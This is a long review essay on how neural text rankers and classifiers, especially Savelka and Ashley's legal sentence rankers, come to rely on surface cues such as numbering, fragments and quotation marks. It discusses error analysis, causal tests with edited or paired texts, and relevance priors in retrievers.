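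The two cues also differ in what the quotation marks enclose. The sentence-only ranker gave low scores to quoted passages of law, which it seems to have recognised mainly by their numbering and references, while the concept-and-sentence ranker gave high scores to sentences with a single quoted term. The "aural transfer" sentence has both kinds of quotation, but Savelka and Ashley don't report where the concept-and-sentence ranker placed it.

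### Sophisticated features or shortcuts?

Savelka and Ashley call the features the rankers learned "surprisingly sophisticated". They argue that an expert could easily write a program to measure sentence length, but would struggle to write one that recognises complicated structure, an abrupt ending, or a statement that one thing is a kind of another. Covering every relevant feature would be harder still. They add that many of the learned features make sense to people.

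This may all be true, but how hard a feature is to program has no bearing on whether it measures content. A model might recognise statutory prose by very subtle signs and still rank sentences badly when a lawyer needs the statute. Sophistication doesn't guarantee a better ranking either, since Savelka and Ashley's earlier system with hand-made features beat the sentence-only ranker.

On the shortcut reading, the ranker learned rules that fail when a sentence's form is a poor guide to its usefulness, as with "aural transfer" and the avionics sentence. But the sentence-only ranker may have had no better option. It didn't have the source provision, so it had to estimate from the sentence alone whether a passage repeated the provision, and the signs of a statutory quotation were good evidence. If so, the failure came from the input rather than the learning.

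This defence works better for some cues than for others. Ranking headings low needs no defence. But the concept-and-sentence ranker had all the words of the switchblade sentence and could have recognised it as an explanation without the quotation marks. If its score depended heavily on the marks, missing information would not explain why.

Both readings assume that the rankers used the cues Savelka and Ashley describe. Their evidence for this comes mainly from reading examples, along with a plot of the model's attention weights that they advise interpreting cautiously.

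### Reading the top and bottom of a ranking

This is error analysis, which *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) describes as examining by hand the cases where a system's output differs from the human annotation, to find the cause. The paper distinguishes systematic errors, which share one cause and may disappear with one fix, from random errors, which don't. If the sentence-only ranker ranks sentences low because they contain legal references, the "aural transfer" failure is systematic and should also occur with other concepts that have a legal definition.

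Errors in a ranking are sentences placed too high or too low. They are harder to collect than a classifier's wrong labels, so readers usually look at the two ends of the list, where a no-value sentence near the top or a high-value sentence near the bottom is a clear error. This saves time, but it leaves out the middle, where other cues may matter more. It also encourages readers to look for properties that the extreme sentences share, and people find such properties very easily.

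*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons in BERT, each of which is one of the 768 numbers in the vector for a sentence, and collected the ten sentences that gave a neuron its highest values. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences for the same neuron began with dates and described historical events, while the top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

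Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons. But both saw patterns about as often for arbitrary mixtures of neurons, in 27 of 33 sets. Even with random sentences, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of 29 sets. The patterns they noted included quoted speech, sentence fragments and very long sentences.

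A ranker also computes its score from a vector of this kind, so a clear pattern at the top of its list is weak evidence that it learned to detect that pattern. The comparison isn't exact, because Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ties a ranker's score to the labels, so patterns in its rankings should be stronger evidence of what it learned than patterns from an arbitrary mixture. The experiment still suggests two precautions that Savelka and Ashley don't report taking, which are to mix random sentences into what the reader sees and to repeat the reading on sentences from another source.

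Comparing several systems on the same query also helps, since a query may be hard for every system. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) describes a six-week workshop in 2003 where 28 people from 12 organisations spent part of their time studying why search systems failed on particular queries. Each query took 11 to 40 person-hours, and they finished 45 of the 150 available. They concluded that when several systems did badly on a query, the root cause was probably the same for all of them, even though the systems retrieved different documents.

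Savelka and Ashley compared two rankers by picking out the three sentences that one identified as valuable and the other didn't. This comparison makes their account of the "qualify as" pattern more convincing than a list of top sentences would, because it links the difference in results to the only input the rankers didn't share.

### What a claim about a cue needs

To test the claim that the sentence-only ranker gives low scores to sentences with numbering, we first need a definition of numbering that two people would apply in the same way, such as "contains a number or single letter in brackets". We then need to count the sentences with and without numbering, and how many in each group have no value.

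Researchers often summarise such counts as an odds ratio. Suppose that 80 of the 100 sentences with numbering in a collection have no value, as do 450 of the 900 sentences without it. The odds of having no value are 80 to 20, or 4, with numbering and 450 to 450, or 1, without it, so the odds ratio is 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that numbering gives no information about the label.

The odds ratio describes the dataset, not the ranker. The 20 numbered sentences that do have value can show what the ranker relies on, because their numbering suggests the wrong label. If the ranker places them about as low as the other 80, it is probably following the numbering or something that comes with it. If it ranks them correctly, it must be using other information.

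Other explanations are also possible. "Communication & Navigation Equipment" has no verb, but its low rank could also be due to its short length, its capitalised words or its missing full stop. *Do It Right!* recommends checking whether errors vary with input length, which here would mean comparing short fragments with short complete sentences. In the statutory example, the words "independent economic value, actual or potential" may have appeared many times in RoBERTa's pre-training data, so the model might recognise the wording of a statute regardless of numbering or syntax.

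Finally, someone has to change the cue and see whether the score changes. Savelka and Ashley report no such edits, and they don't count how often any cue occurs or how often the rule behind it fails. They mostly word their claims carefully, writing "it appears" about the ranker's response to numbering and saying that it "seems to have developed a certain tendency" to favour statements of the form "X is Y". But they also write that a handful of examples "demonstrate" how the model detects very complex features, which examples alone cannot do. The paper was mainly meant to introduce a dataset and a set of rankers, and its list of cues is best read as a set of good hypotheses.

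### From a sample of errors to the whole dataset

Small samples and loose definitions were common in error analysis at the time. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers with manual error analyses. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Their interactive tool, also called Errudite, lets a researcher write a hypothesis as a precise query, run it on all examples, including those the model got right, and rewrite the matching examples to test whether the suspected cause is responsible for the errors.

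BiDAF, a model that answers a question by selecting words from a passage, illustrates the steps. In many of its errors, it seems to identify the right type of answer, such as a person's name, but picks the wrong name. Four of the ten experts in the user study independently proposed a version of this explanation. A query found 192 errors that fit it, 5.7% of the total.

BiDAF's correct answers made the explanation look much weaker. The model was exactly right on 68% of all questions, and on 79% of those where the passage contained other candidates of the right type, so such passages weren't a particular weakness. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF now gave the correct answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it selected the same place in the text, including the symbol. The wrong candidate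 had therefore caused about half of these errors.

The study also showed how much people differ when they apply the same description. Wu and colleagues asked the ten experts to reproduce a published category, errors with imprecise answer boundaries. One expert included answers that were off by at most two words at either end, which covered 22.1% of all errors. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, which covered 13.8%. The largest group any expert produced covered 45.2%. Yet on average the experts rated their confidence that they had reproduced the category faithfully at 4.8 out of 5. "Abrupt ending" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean a missing full stop, a final semicolon or an incomplete clause, and each definition would pick out different sentences.

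Errudite depends on a person to think of the hypothesis, but later tools generate hypotheses automatically. *iSEA* (2022) extracts groups of examples in which a model makes many errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) searches for combinations of words that distinguish a classifier's wrong predictions from its correct ones, and chooses a small set of patterns that overlap as little as possible. Other projects use a language model to read the errors. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) uses one to name and group the types of error it finds in individual cases, and *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses one to sort errors into a taxonomy. Categories described in words can be as ambiguous as those that the experts tried to reproduce.

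### Testing whether a model depends on a cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by having a language model write every hypothesis as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The paper mainly studies BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on the inference dataset MultiNLI.

GPT-4o read small batches of examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. After repairing faulty code and removing duplicates, Ravuru and Srivastava had 172 left. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and selected the ten best.

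They then checked the trained models in two ways. The first used examples that contained a pattern but had a different label from the one the pattern usually predicts. A pattern passed if a model chose that usual label more often than it did without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both models.

For the second check, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked the label. A pattern counted as a cause if removing it produced a statistically significant drop, averaging more than 3 percentage points, in the model's probability for the usual label. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

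| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
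| Absolute words with opposite meanings, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four other patterns had seemed to influence RoBERTa's errors, but removing them did not confirm this. Savelka and Ashley built their rankers on the same version of RoBERTa, and their evidence for most cues is weaker than the first of these two checks.

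Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise that the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, and conclude that a strong correlation in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. The general point is sound, but this pattern is a poor example of it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for negation words, but they had only 27 edited examples for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation. They calculate that a test with 27 examples had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed for BERT, so it remains unclear whether the models use the pattern.

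Their results on film reviews are more informative. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the labels well, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a cause. Because the edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, the rest of the text still expressed it. A model that judged the whole review should therefore give much the same answer after the edits, as BERT did.

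The method depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. But an edit can also change other things, and when several patterns occurred in one example, GPT-4o removed them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for each pattern. The method also cannot test hypotheses that nobody can write as code, such as a preference for a certain style. One full run on MultiNLI cost only $9.54 in language model fees.

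Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers used to test reward models. In one subset, answers with more than three bullet points were more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.11. In the safety subset, answers that refused a request involving personal information were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing may be the right response to such a request, so a high odds ratio alone doesn't show that a feature is a shortcut. They didn't test any reward models at this stage, so these figures describe only the dataset.

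Savelka and Ashley released their labelled sentences, so a researcher could apply the same steps to the legal cues. In the "aural transfer" sentence, the researcher could delete the public law number and the other references but keep the definition, so that the sentence would still deserve the label "high value". If the ranker's score rose, the references had helped to keep it low. If it didn't, the researcher could next vary the quotation marks, the length and the statutory wording.

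## How form comes to predict the label

The four labels in Savelka and Ashley's dataset concern what a sentence adds to the source provision, and their definitions don't mention numbering, punctuation or length. If a ranker learned to give low scores to sentences with certain forms, something about how the dataset was made must have linked those forms to the labels.

### What "no value" means

Any word-for-word quotation of the source provision has no value, because it adds nothing to the provision. The dataset probably contains such quotations, because Savelka and Ashley collected sentences by searching for the concept, and any quotation that includes the concept matches the search.

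Legislators number clauses, refer to other sections and pack long lists into a single sentence, so a quotation from a statute often looks unlike a judge's own prose. Even if an annotator ignored its form and chose "no value" by comparing the quotation with the provision, the form would still predict the label.

The link between form and label varies by concept. If three-quarters of the statute-like sentences for a concept repeat its own provision, at least three-quarters of them have no value. For "aural transfer", a court quoted a definition from a different provision, and that statute-like sentence received the highest label. Savelka and Ashley don't report how often either kind of sentence occurs.

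This link should also hold in new court decisions if annotators use the same definition of "no value". A search tool for lawyers who want the exact wording of a law would need the opposite rule.

### Splitting court decisions into sentences

Software has trouble finding where sentences end in legal texts. In ordinary prose, a full stop usually marks the end of a sentence, but the "aural transfer" sentence has six of them in abbreviations such as "Pub. L." and "U.S.C." before it ends. In a statutory list, one grammatical sentence may run over many numbered lines with a semicolon after each, and the software has to treat the list either as one very long sentence or as a series of fragments.

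In 2017, Savelka and three co-authors published a study of this problem in US court decisions, and Savelka and Ashley used the resulting software to prepare their dataset. Some items in the dataset are clearly not whole sentences. One is the no-value fragment that ends with the number of the next list item. Another begins to define a "semiconductor chip product" and stops at a dash after the words "any product", probably where a list began.

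Savelka and Ashley say they used the software, and they print these fragments, but they don't say that the software caused them. The inference that it did is plausible, since a judge would hardly end a sentence with a stray number, but only a comparison with the original decisions could confirm it.

If the inference is right, splitting made the cue stronger. A complete quotation from a statute can read like any other sentence, and a ranker may need to see the provision to recognise the repetition. A fragment with a missing subject and a leftover number looks odd even without the provision. But a broken ending didn't always lead to a low rank. The concept-and-sentence ranker placed the semiconductor fragment high, although the fragment only quotes the provision and has no value.

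### Traces of deleted citations

In the legal dataset, a fragment's odd form is connected with its low value. But data preparation can also create cues unrelated to the task, as Wright and Augenstein (2021) explain in *CiteWorth*. They wanted to train models to recognise which sentences in scientific papers need a citation. They didn't need annotators, because a program could check whether each sentence contained a citation, record the answer as the label and then delete any citation.

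Deleting a citation can damage the sentence. In their example, removing the authors' names from the middle of a sentence leaves "The work of has shown this in previous work". A stray comma or an empty pair of brackets would have the same effect. A model could learn to detect this damage, which occurs only in sentences that had a citation, instead of learning which claims need a source. Detecting the damage would be useless to someone writing a new paper, because the draft contains no deleted citations.

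Wright and Augenstein took several precautions:

- They accepted only citations at the end of a sentence, in brackets, where deletion does the least harm.
- They removed leftover punctuation and searched for endings such as "see", "of" and "by" that suggest a missing citation.
- They required every sentence to start with a capital letter, end with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and have at least 20 characters.
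- They dropped the whole paragraph if any sentence in it failed a check.

The last rule matters because it applies to sentences both with and without citations. If it had applied only to sentences with citations, headings and fragments would have remained only among those without, and this difference could have become a cue.

An expert then examined 1,000 sentences from the finished dataset and 1,000 from a simpler version, in which a program had only deleted the citations. In the simpler version, 7.2% of sentences still had some sign of a citation, compared with 1.9% in the finished dataset. Half the sentences in each sample were citing sentences, so if all the signs were in that half, about one in seven citing sentences in the simpler version had a sign that revealed its label.

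The final dataset has almost 1.2 million sentences from ten scientific fields. Wright and Augenstein don't compare models trained on the two versions, so it is unknown how much the traces would have raised a model's score. Their cleaning left the dataset with no sentences that have a citation in the middle, so a model trained on it may do worse on claims that authors usually support that way.

### Which rule a pre-trained model prefers

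A cue in the data matters only if the model learns to rely on it. When two rules fit the training labels equally well, the model's pre-training partly determines which one it adopts.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied this in RoBERTa, the model behind the legal rankers. They built 20 tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. For each task, they generated simple sentences from templates and labelled them so that both features predicted the label. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a", and no negative sentence had either property. After fine-tuning, they tested the model on sentences where the two features predicted different labels.

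Their score for each task runs from 1, if the model always follows the linguistic rule, to −1, if it always follows the surface rule. They compared the public version of RoBERTa-base, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, with versions they pre-trained themselves on between 1 million and 1 billion words.

RoBERTa-base was the only model that regularly followed the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The others mostly followed the surface rule, even though most of them learned the linguistic rule almost perfectly in control tasks without a competing surface cue. An inability to detect the linguistic features therefore doesn't fully explain their reliance on the surface rule.

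A few counterexamples could change this. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones for which only the linguistic rule gave the right label. The version pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pre-trained on 10 million and 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and the version pre-trained on 1 million never switched completely. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences.

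The type of surface cue also made a large difference. The models strongly preferred rules about capital letters to linguistic rules. They showed a weaker preference for rules about particular words and word order, and seldom relied on sentence length. Section headings in the legal dataset are both short and capitalised. If this result carries over, the ranker is more likely to have recognised them by their capitals than by their length.

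The result may not carry over, because the experiment used artificial sentences and very simple features. It is much harder to determine whether a sentence explains a legal concept than whether its verb ends in "-ing", and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pre-training before they prefer such abstract properties.

Later results suggest that more text alone isn't enough. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 competition that used a filtered version of the same tasks. RoBERTa-base averaged 0.24, and Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, scored 0.26. ELC-BERT, the winning entry in one category, scored 0.47 with a training corpus only about 3% as large as BERT's. Its different design and its hundreds of passes through the corpus could each have contributed.

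### How easy a cue is to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed a way to predict which feature a model will use. They measured how hard it is to train a classifier to detect a feature, starting from the pre-trained model. The measure is called minimum description length (MDL). It is the number of bits needed to communicate the feature's value for every example with the help of the classifier, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. They then compared the surface cue with the target, the property that really determines the label:

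relative extractability = MDL(cue) / MDL(target)

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the cue.

The first experiment trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, using the presence of the number 2 as the cue. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the 2, the network learned the right rule even if just 0.1% of the training sequences contained a 2 without the target. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, which is far harder to detect, the network kept making mistakes even if a large share of the training data contradicted the cue.

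Next, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a cue. In one example, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the cue was that the grammatical sentences in the training data were longer. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. They note that they did not establish cause, which would require changing how extractable a feature is and observing the effect.

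This account predicts that the legal rankers will tend strongly to rely on form. A number in brackets is easy to detect, whereas finding out whether a sentence adds anything to a provision requires comparing two texts. The provision-and-sentence ranker could make that comparison, but it would probably need many valuable sentences in statutory form to learn that form alone isn't enough, and such sentences seem to be rare. The sentence-only ranker couldn't make the comparison however many counterexamples it was trained on. Nobody appears to have measured MDL on the legal data, so these remain predictions.

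Researchers have also looked for this tendency in other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of fine-tuning chatbots on data with a weak (10%) or strong (90%) misleading correlation. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best in every case.

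The problem persists in larger models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on facts such as which country a city is in. They gave each subject area its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the facts correctly with the pattern from training, but only 40% with a pattern from another subject area. When they kept the original pattern and replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%.

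The result with opposites is weak evidence by itself, because a model that has memorised a link between Paris and France might answer "France" to almost anything about Paris. The drop from 94% to 40% is harder to explain by memorisation, since the pairs of names stayed the same. The effect varied among models that the researchers hadn't fine-tuned. On an inference dataset, using synonyms and a pattern from another area lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from 61% to 46%, but lowered Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

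### Planting a cue in a search engine's training data

These experiments concern classification and recall. Valentini and colleagues studied search, where training data have an additional source of bias. Annotators can read only a tiny part of a large collection, and developers usually treat the remaining "unjudged" documents as non-relevant when they train a retriever (a model that searches the whole collection). If annotators tend to see certain types of document, the retriever may learn that those types are relevant and others aren't.

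Valentini and colleagues call this learned tendency a relevance prior. Formally, it is P(R | d), the probability that a document *d* counts as relevant before anyone specifies a query. A search engine needs P(R | q, d), which also depends on the query *q*.

Their experiment with the planted string "[X]" shows that a retriever can pick up such a prior. They used 1,000 training queries, each with one relevant document, and about 200,000 unjudged documents with similar topics and lengths. They added the string to a share *M* of the relevant documents and a share 1 − *M* of the unjudged ones, and varied *M*. At *M* = 0.9, for example, 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the unjudged ones carried the string. The string identified relevant documents perfectly at *M* = 1.0 and gave no information about relevance at *M* = 0.5.

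To measure the effect, they used findability, which is how high a document ranks, on average, for the queries it answers:

findability(d) = average of 1 / rank(d) over all queries for which d is relevant

A rank worse than 100th counts as zero. A document that ranks 1st for one query, 4th for a second and 250th for a third has a findability of (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.42.

Half of the relevant documents in the test data carried the string. The retrievers trained with *M* = 0.5 found relevant documents with and without the string equally well. A gap between the two groups appeared at *M* = 0.9 and was wider at *M* = 1.0. The researchers had changed only the share of training documents with the string, so this is good evidence that the bias in the data caused the gap. Researchers have planted lists in reward-model training data in much the same way.

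### Relevance priors in real retrievers

Nobody plants a string in real training data, so a prior has to be detected in another way. Valentini and colleagues took BGE, a bi-encoder whose training data are public, and computed its vector for each document without changing the model ("frozen embeddings"). They then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell relevant documents from non-relevant ones using the vector alone:

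P(R | d) = σ(w · vector(d) + b)

The classifier learns one weight for each number in the vector and a constant *b*. It never receives a query, so if it can identify relevant documents in new data, the vectors must contain information about which documents tend to count as relevant.

The researchers tested this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unjudged one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was about 0.93 on FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), 0.84 on MIRACL (questions about Wikipedia), and 0.76 on Natural Questions (real Google searches). It was 0.55 on LoTTE (answers from online forums) and close to chance on two scientific and medical datasets.

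Mistral-7B, the language model that BGE's developers fine-tuned, already contained some of this information. On the same test, BGE had a higher AUC than Mistral-7B on eight of ten datasets, and the difference was clear on five. Fine-tuning as a whole therefore seems to have strengthened the prior. But BGE's training data also include classification and other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search labels.

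Different retrievers also favoured similar documents. Scores derived from BGE and two other bi-encoders, GTE and NV-Embed, correlated at 0.49 to 0.54 on LoTTE and 0.55 to 0.69 on MIRACL. The three models share much of their training data, so we would expect this similarity if the preferences came from the data. But it doesn't show that unrelated datasets would produce the same preferences.

A low prior may make a relevant document harder to find. On most datasets, documents with a higher prior had higher findability in all three retrievers, though on several the trend was weak. BM25, which learns nothing from labels, showed no consistent trend. But documents with a high prior might be easier to find for other reasons. For instance, they tend to be longer, which gives a query more text to match.

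To rule out such explanations, Valentini and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with priors in the top 10% and matched each with a similar paragraph from the bottom 10%. They matched on ten features, including length, vocabulary, the frequency of names and numbers, and position in the article. One pair was the opening paragraphs of articles on the National Railway Museum in York and on a historic commercial building in a small Iowa town. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph.

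The three retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily. The gap was much smaller for BM25, which can't have learned a prior from labels. That BM25 had a gap at all suggests that some differences in difficulty remained after matching, perhaps in the queries. These differences are unlikely to explain the much larger gap for the three retrievers.

Valentini and colleagues regard only the "[X]" experiment as causal evidence and describe the results on real benchmarks as suggestive. The matched pairs may still differ in ways that the ten features don't capture. The researchers found worse results for some relevant documents than for others, but no drop in overall search quality.

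### What favoured documents look like

To find out which properties of a document raise its prior score, Valentini and colleagues gave a language model 500 pairs of documents, each with one low-prior and one high-prior document, and asked it to describe the difference. A second model then used the description to sort 250 new documents into the two groups, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

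| Collection | High prior | Low prior | Accuracy of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRACL (Wikipedia paragraphs) | Full paragraphs that explain a subject | One or two sentences, single bullet points, section headings | 0.78 |
| LoTTE (forum answers) | Theory, background and complete proofs | Practical steps, commands and hints | 0.74 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | Clean, factual text | Broken lists with stray numbers, garbled characters, advertising | 0.69 |
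| SCIDOCS (scientific abstracts) | Health and behaviour, often with capitalised headings | Computing and mathematics, in a single paragraph | 0.59 |

The low-prior Wikipedia and web texts closely resemble the fragments that the sentence-only ranker put at the bottom. A low score often makes sense for both, since a heading or a garbled advertisement will rarely answer a question. But a set of practical steps may be exactly the right answer for someone who wants to fix a computer, and a retriever that favours theory will make it harder to find.

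The descriptions mix form with subject matter. In SCIDOCS, medical abstracts are more likely to have headings such as "METHODS", so the retriever might favour the headings, the medical topics or both. Someone would have to edit the documents to find out which property matters, as with patterns that people notice at the ends of a ranking. An accuracy of 0.59 also means the description misses much of what separates the two groups.

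When the researchers compared relevant documents with unjudged ones, they could often trace the difference to how the dataset was made. For MIRACL, question writers saw only the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, so the relevant paragraphs are mostly introductions that name and define their subject. Many unjudged paragraphs come from later in an article and begin with an unexplained "he" or "it". For FEVER, the claims came from popular articles, so the relevant documents are mostly detailed texts about well-known subjects, and the unjudged ones are mostly short entries on obscure subjects.

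The legal dataset doesn't have this particular problem, because the annotators labelled every sentence the search retrieved. Its cues come from the label definitions and probably from sentence splitting. But the sentence-only ranker, like the logistic regression, had to estimate a text's value without a query. Savelka and Ashley trained it to produce a relevance prior, and that prior is its whole score.

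The other two legal rankers are cross-encoders. Valentini and colleagues studied only bi-encoders, on English datasets, so they leave open whether cross-encoders have similar priors. A cross-encoder can represent the same sentence differently for each concept. That might weaken a prior, but it would not by itself cause training to remove one that helps predict the labels.

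## Testing a ranker with paired texts

A tester can check whether a surface cue influences a ranker by giving it two texts that differ, as far as possible, only in that cue, and comparing the scores. Ravuru and Srivastava did something similar when they removed patterns from inference examples. The test is harder with a ranker because its scores have meaning only relative to each other, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts.

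### From two scores to an average effect

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *ABNIRML*, worked out a general procedure for search rankers. Each sample consists of a query and two texts, A and B. Text A has the property under test and text B lacks it. The ranker scores both texts for the query, and the sample gets one of these values:

- +1 if score(A) − score(B) > δ
- −1 if score(A) − score(B) < −δ
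- 0 if the difference lies in between

The tester then averages the values over all samples. An average of 1 means that the ranker scored the text with the property clearly higher in every sample, and −1 means that it scored the other text clearly higher every time. For example, suppose δ is 0.3 and text A scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 higher than text B in three samples and 0.4 lower in a fourth. The values are +1, 0, +1 and −1, which average 0.25.

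Rankers score on different scales, so MacAvaney and colleagues set the threshold δ separately for each one. They had the ranker order the candidates for a set of test queries, then took the median score gap between neighbours across all the top-ten lists. A difference above δ is larger than half of those gaps and has a good chance of moving a text up or down at least one place. The threshold screens out trivial differences, but it treats a difference just above δ the same as one ten times as large.

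An average near 0 can mean that the property hardly matters or that it matters a great deal in both directions. In an earlier version of the paper (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), the researchers replaced 2,501 relevant texts with the query itself and tested EPIC, a fast ranker based on BERT. EPIC scored the bare query clearly higher in 1,321 samples and the real text clearly higher in 1,129. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out, giving an average of 0.08, even though only 51 samples were neutral.

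### Where the pairs come from

The most natural pairs are two real texts for the same query that match in one measurable property and differ in another. MacAvaney and colleagues took these pairs from a collection with human relevance labels. When both texts contained the query words equally often, a BERT ranker still preferred the more relevant one (+0.34), while BM25 did not (−0.03). The BERT ranker must have used something other than keyword counts. When the texts were equally relevant, length made almost no difference to its preference (−0.01). This method's weakness is that two real texts always differ in ways nobody has measured, as Valentini and colleagues' matched paragraphs probably did.

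Testers have more control when they use a program to edit a text and pair the result with the original. They can then test properties, such as word order, that rarely vary on their own. But the edited text may be unlike anything the ranker would be given in practice.

Some datasets made for other purposes contain suitable pairs. One has sentences from English tests with corrections by fluent speakers, and another has formal and informal versions of posts from Yahoo Answers. People wrote both versions, and the meaning stays roughly the same. These datasets often lack a query, so for the corrected sentences, MacAvaney and colleagues used a noun phrase that occurred in both versions as the query.

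Researchers have since used paired answers in the same way to measure how reward models respond to lists and bold text.

### What the tests found about form

The rankers in the study date from around 2020, and most were fine-tuned on MS MARCO, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows average effects for BM25, the BERT ranker, a ranker built on the large version of the language model T5, and ColBERT, which compares a query and a text word by word. A positive number means the ranker preferred the text described in the left-hand column.

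| Preferred text if positive | BM25 | BERT | T5 (large) | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words and punctuation removed | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.80 | −0.68 |
| Words in random order | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Sentences in random order | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| Corrected English | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Formal English | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.07 |

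BM25 ignores word order, so shuffling does not affect it. The other three rankers preferred the intact text, which is reasonable because shuffling can change or destroy a text's meaning. SBERT, a bi-encoder not trained to rank search results, barely responded to shuffling (−0.06). MacAvaney and colleagues infer that sensitivity to word order comes from training for relevance rather than from the underlying language model. Another possible explanation is that SBERT's training, which included recognising sentences with similar meanings, taught it to disregard word order.

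The results for stop words and punctuation are harder to interpret. Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that keyword systems often discard. T5 and ColBERT gave much lower scores to texts without them, but BERT seemed to score those texts higher. The 2020 version breaks this result down by relevance. BERT's average was +0.34 for non-relevant texts and −0.26 for relevant ones. The overall average was positive only because the sample had 6,758 non-relevant texts and 2,501 relevant ones. The T5 ranker in that version averaged −0.83 overall and about the same in both groups.

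The BERT result may mean that the ranker used small words and punctuation partly to tell good answers from bad ones, so removing them brought the two groups closer together. But the result varied with the dataset and the training run. On ANTIQUE, a collection of open-ended questions, the BERT ranker's average was −0.25 instead of +0.18. MacAvaney and colleagues then trained five copies of the ranker that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their averages ranged from −0.33 to +0.31.

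A finding about how "BERT" responds to surface cues may apply to only one trained copy of it. Results varied more between copies on this test than on any other. Over all tests, the standard deviation between copies averaged about 0.04 for matched natural texts, 0.11 for edited texts and 0.10 for borrowed pairs.

Adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a text raised its score in all three language-model rankers. Their response to length was too weak to explain the increase. An irrelevant sentence should clearly lower a text's value, if it affects it at all, yet someone could add one to make a page rank higher.

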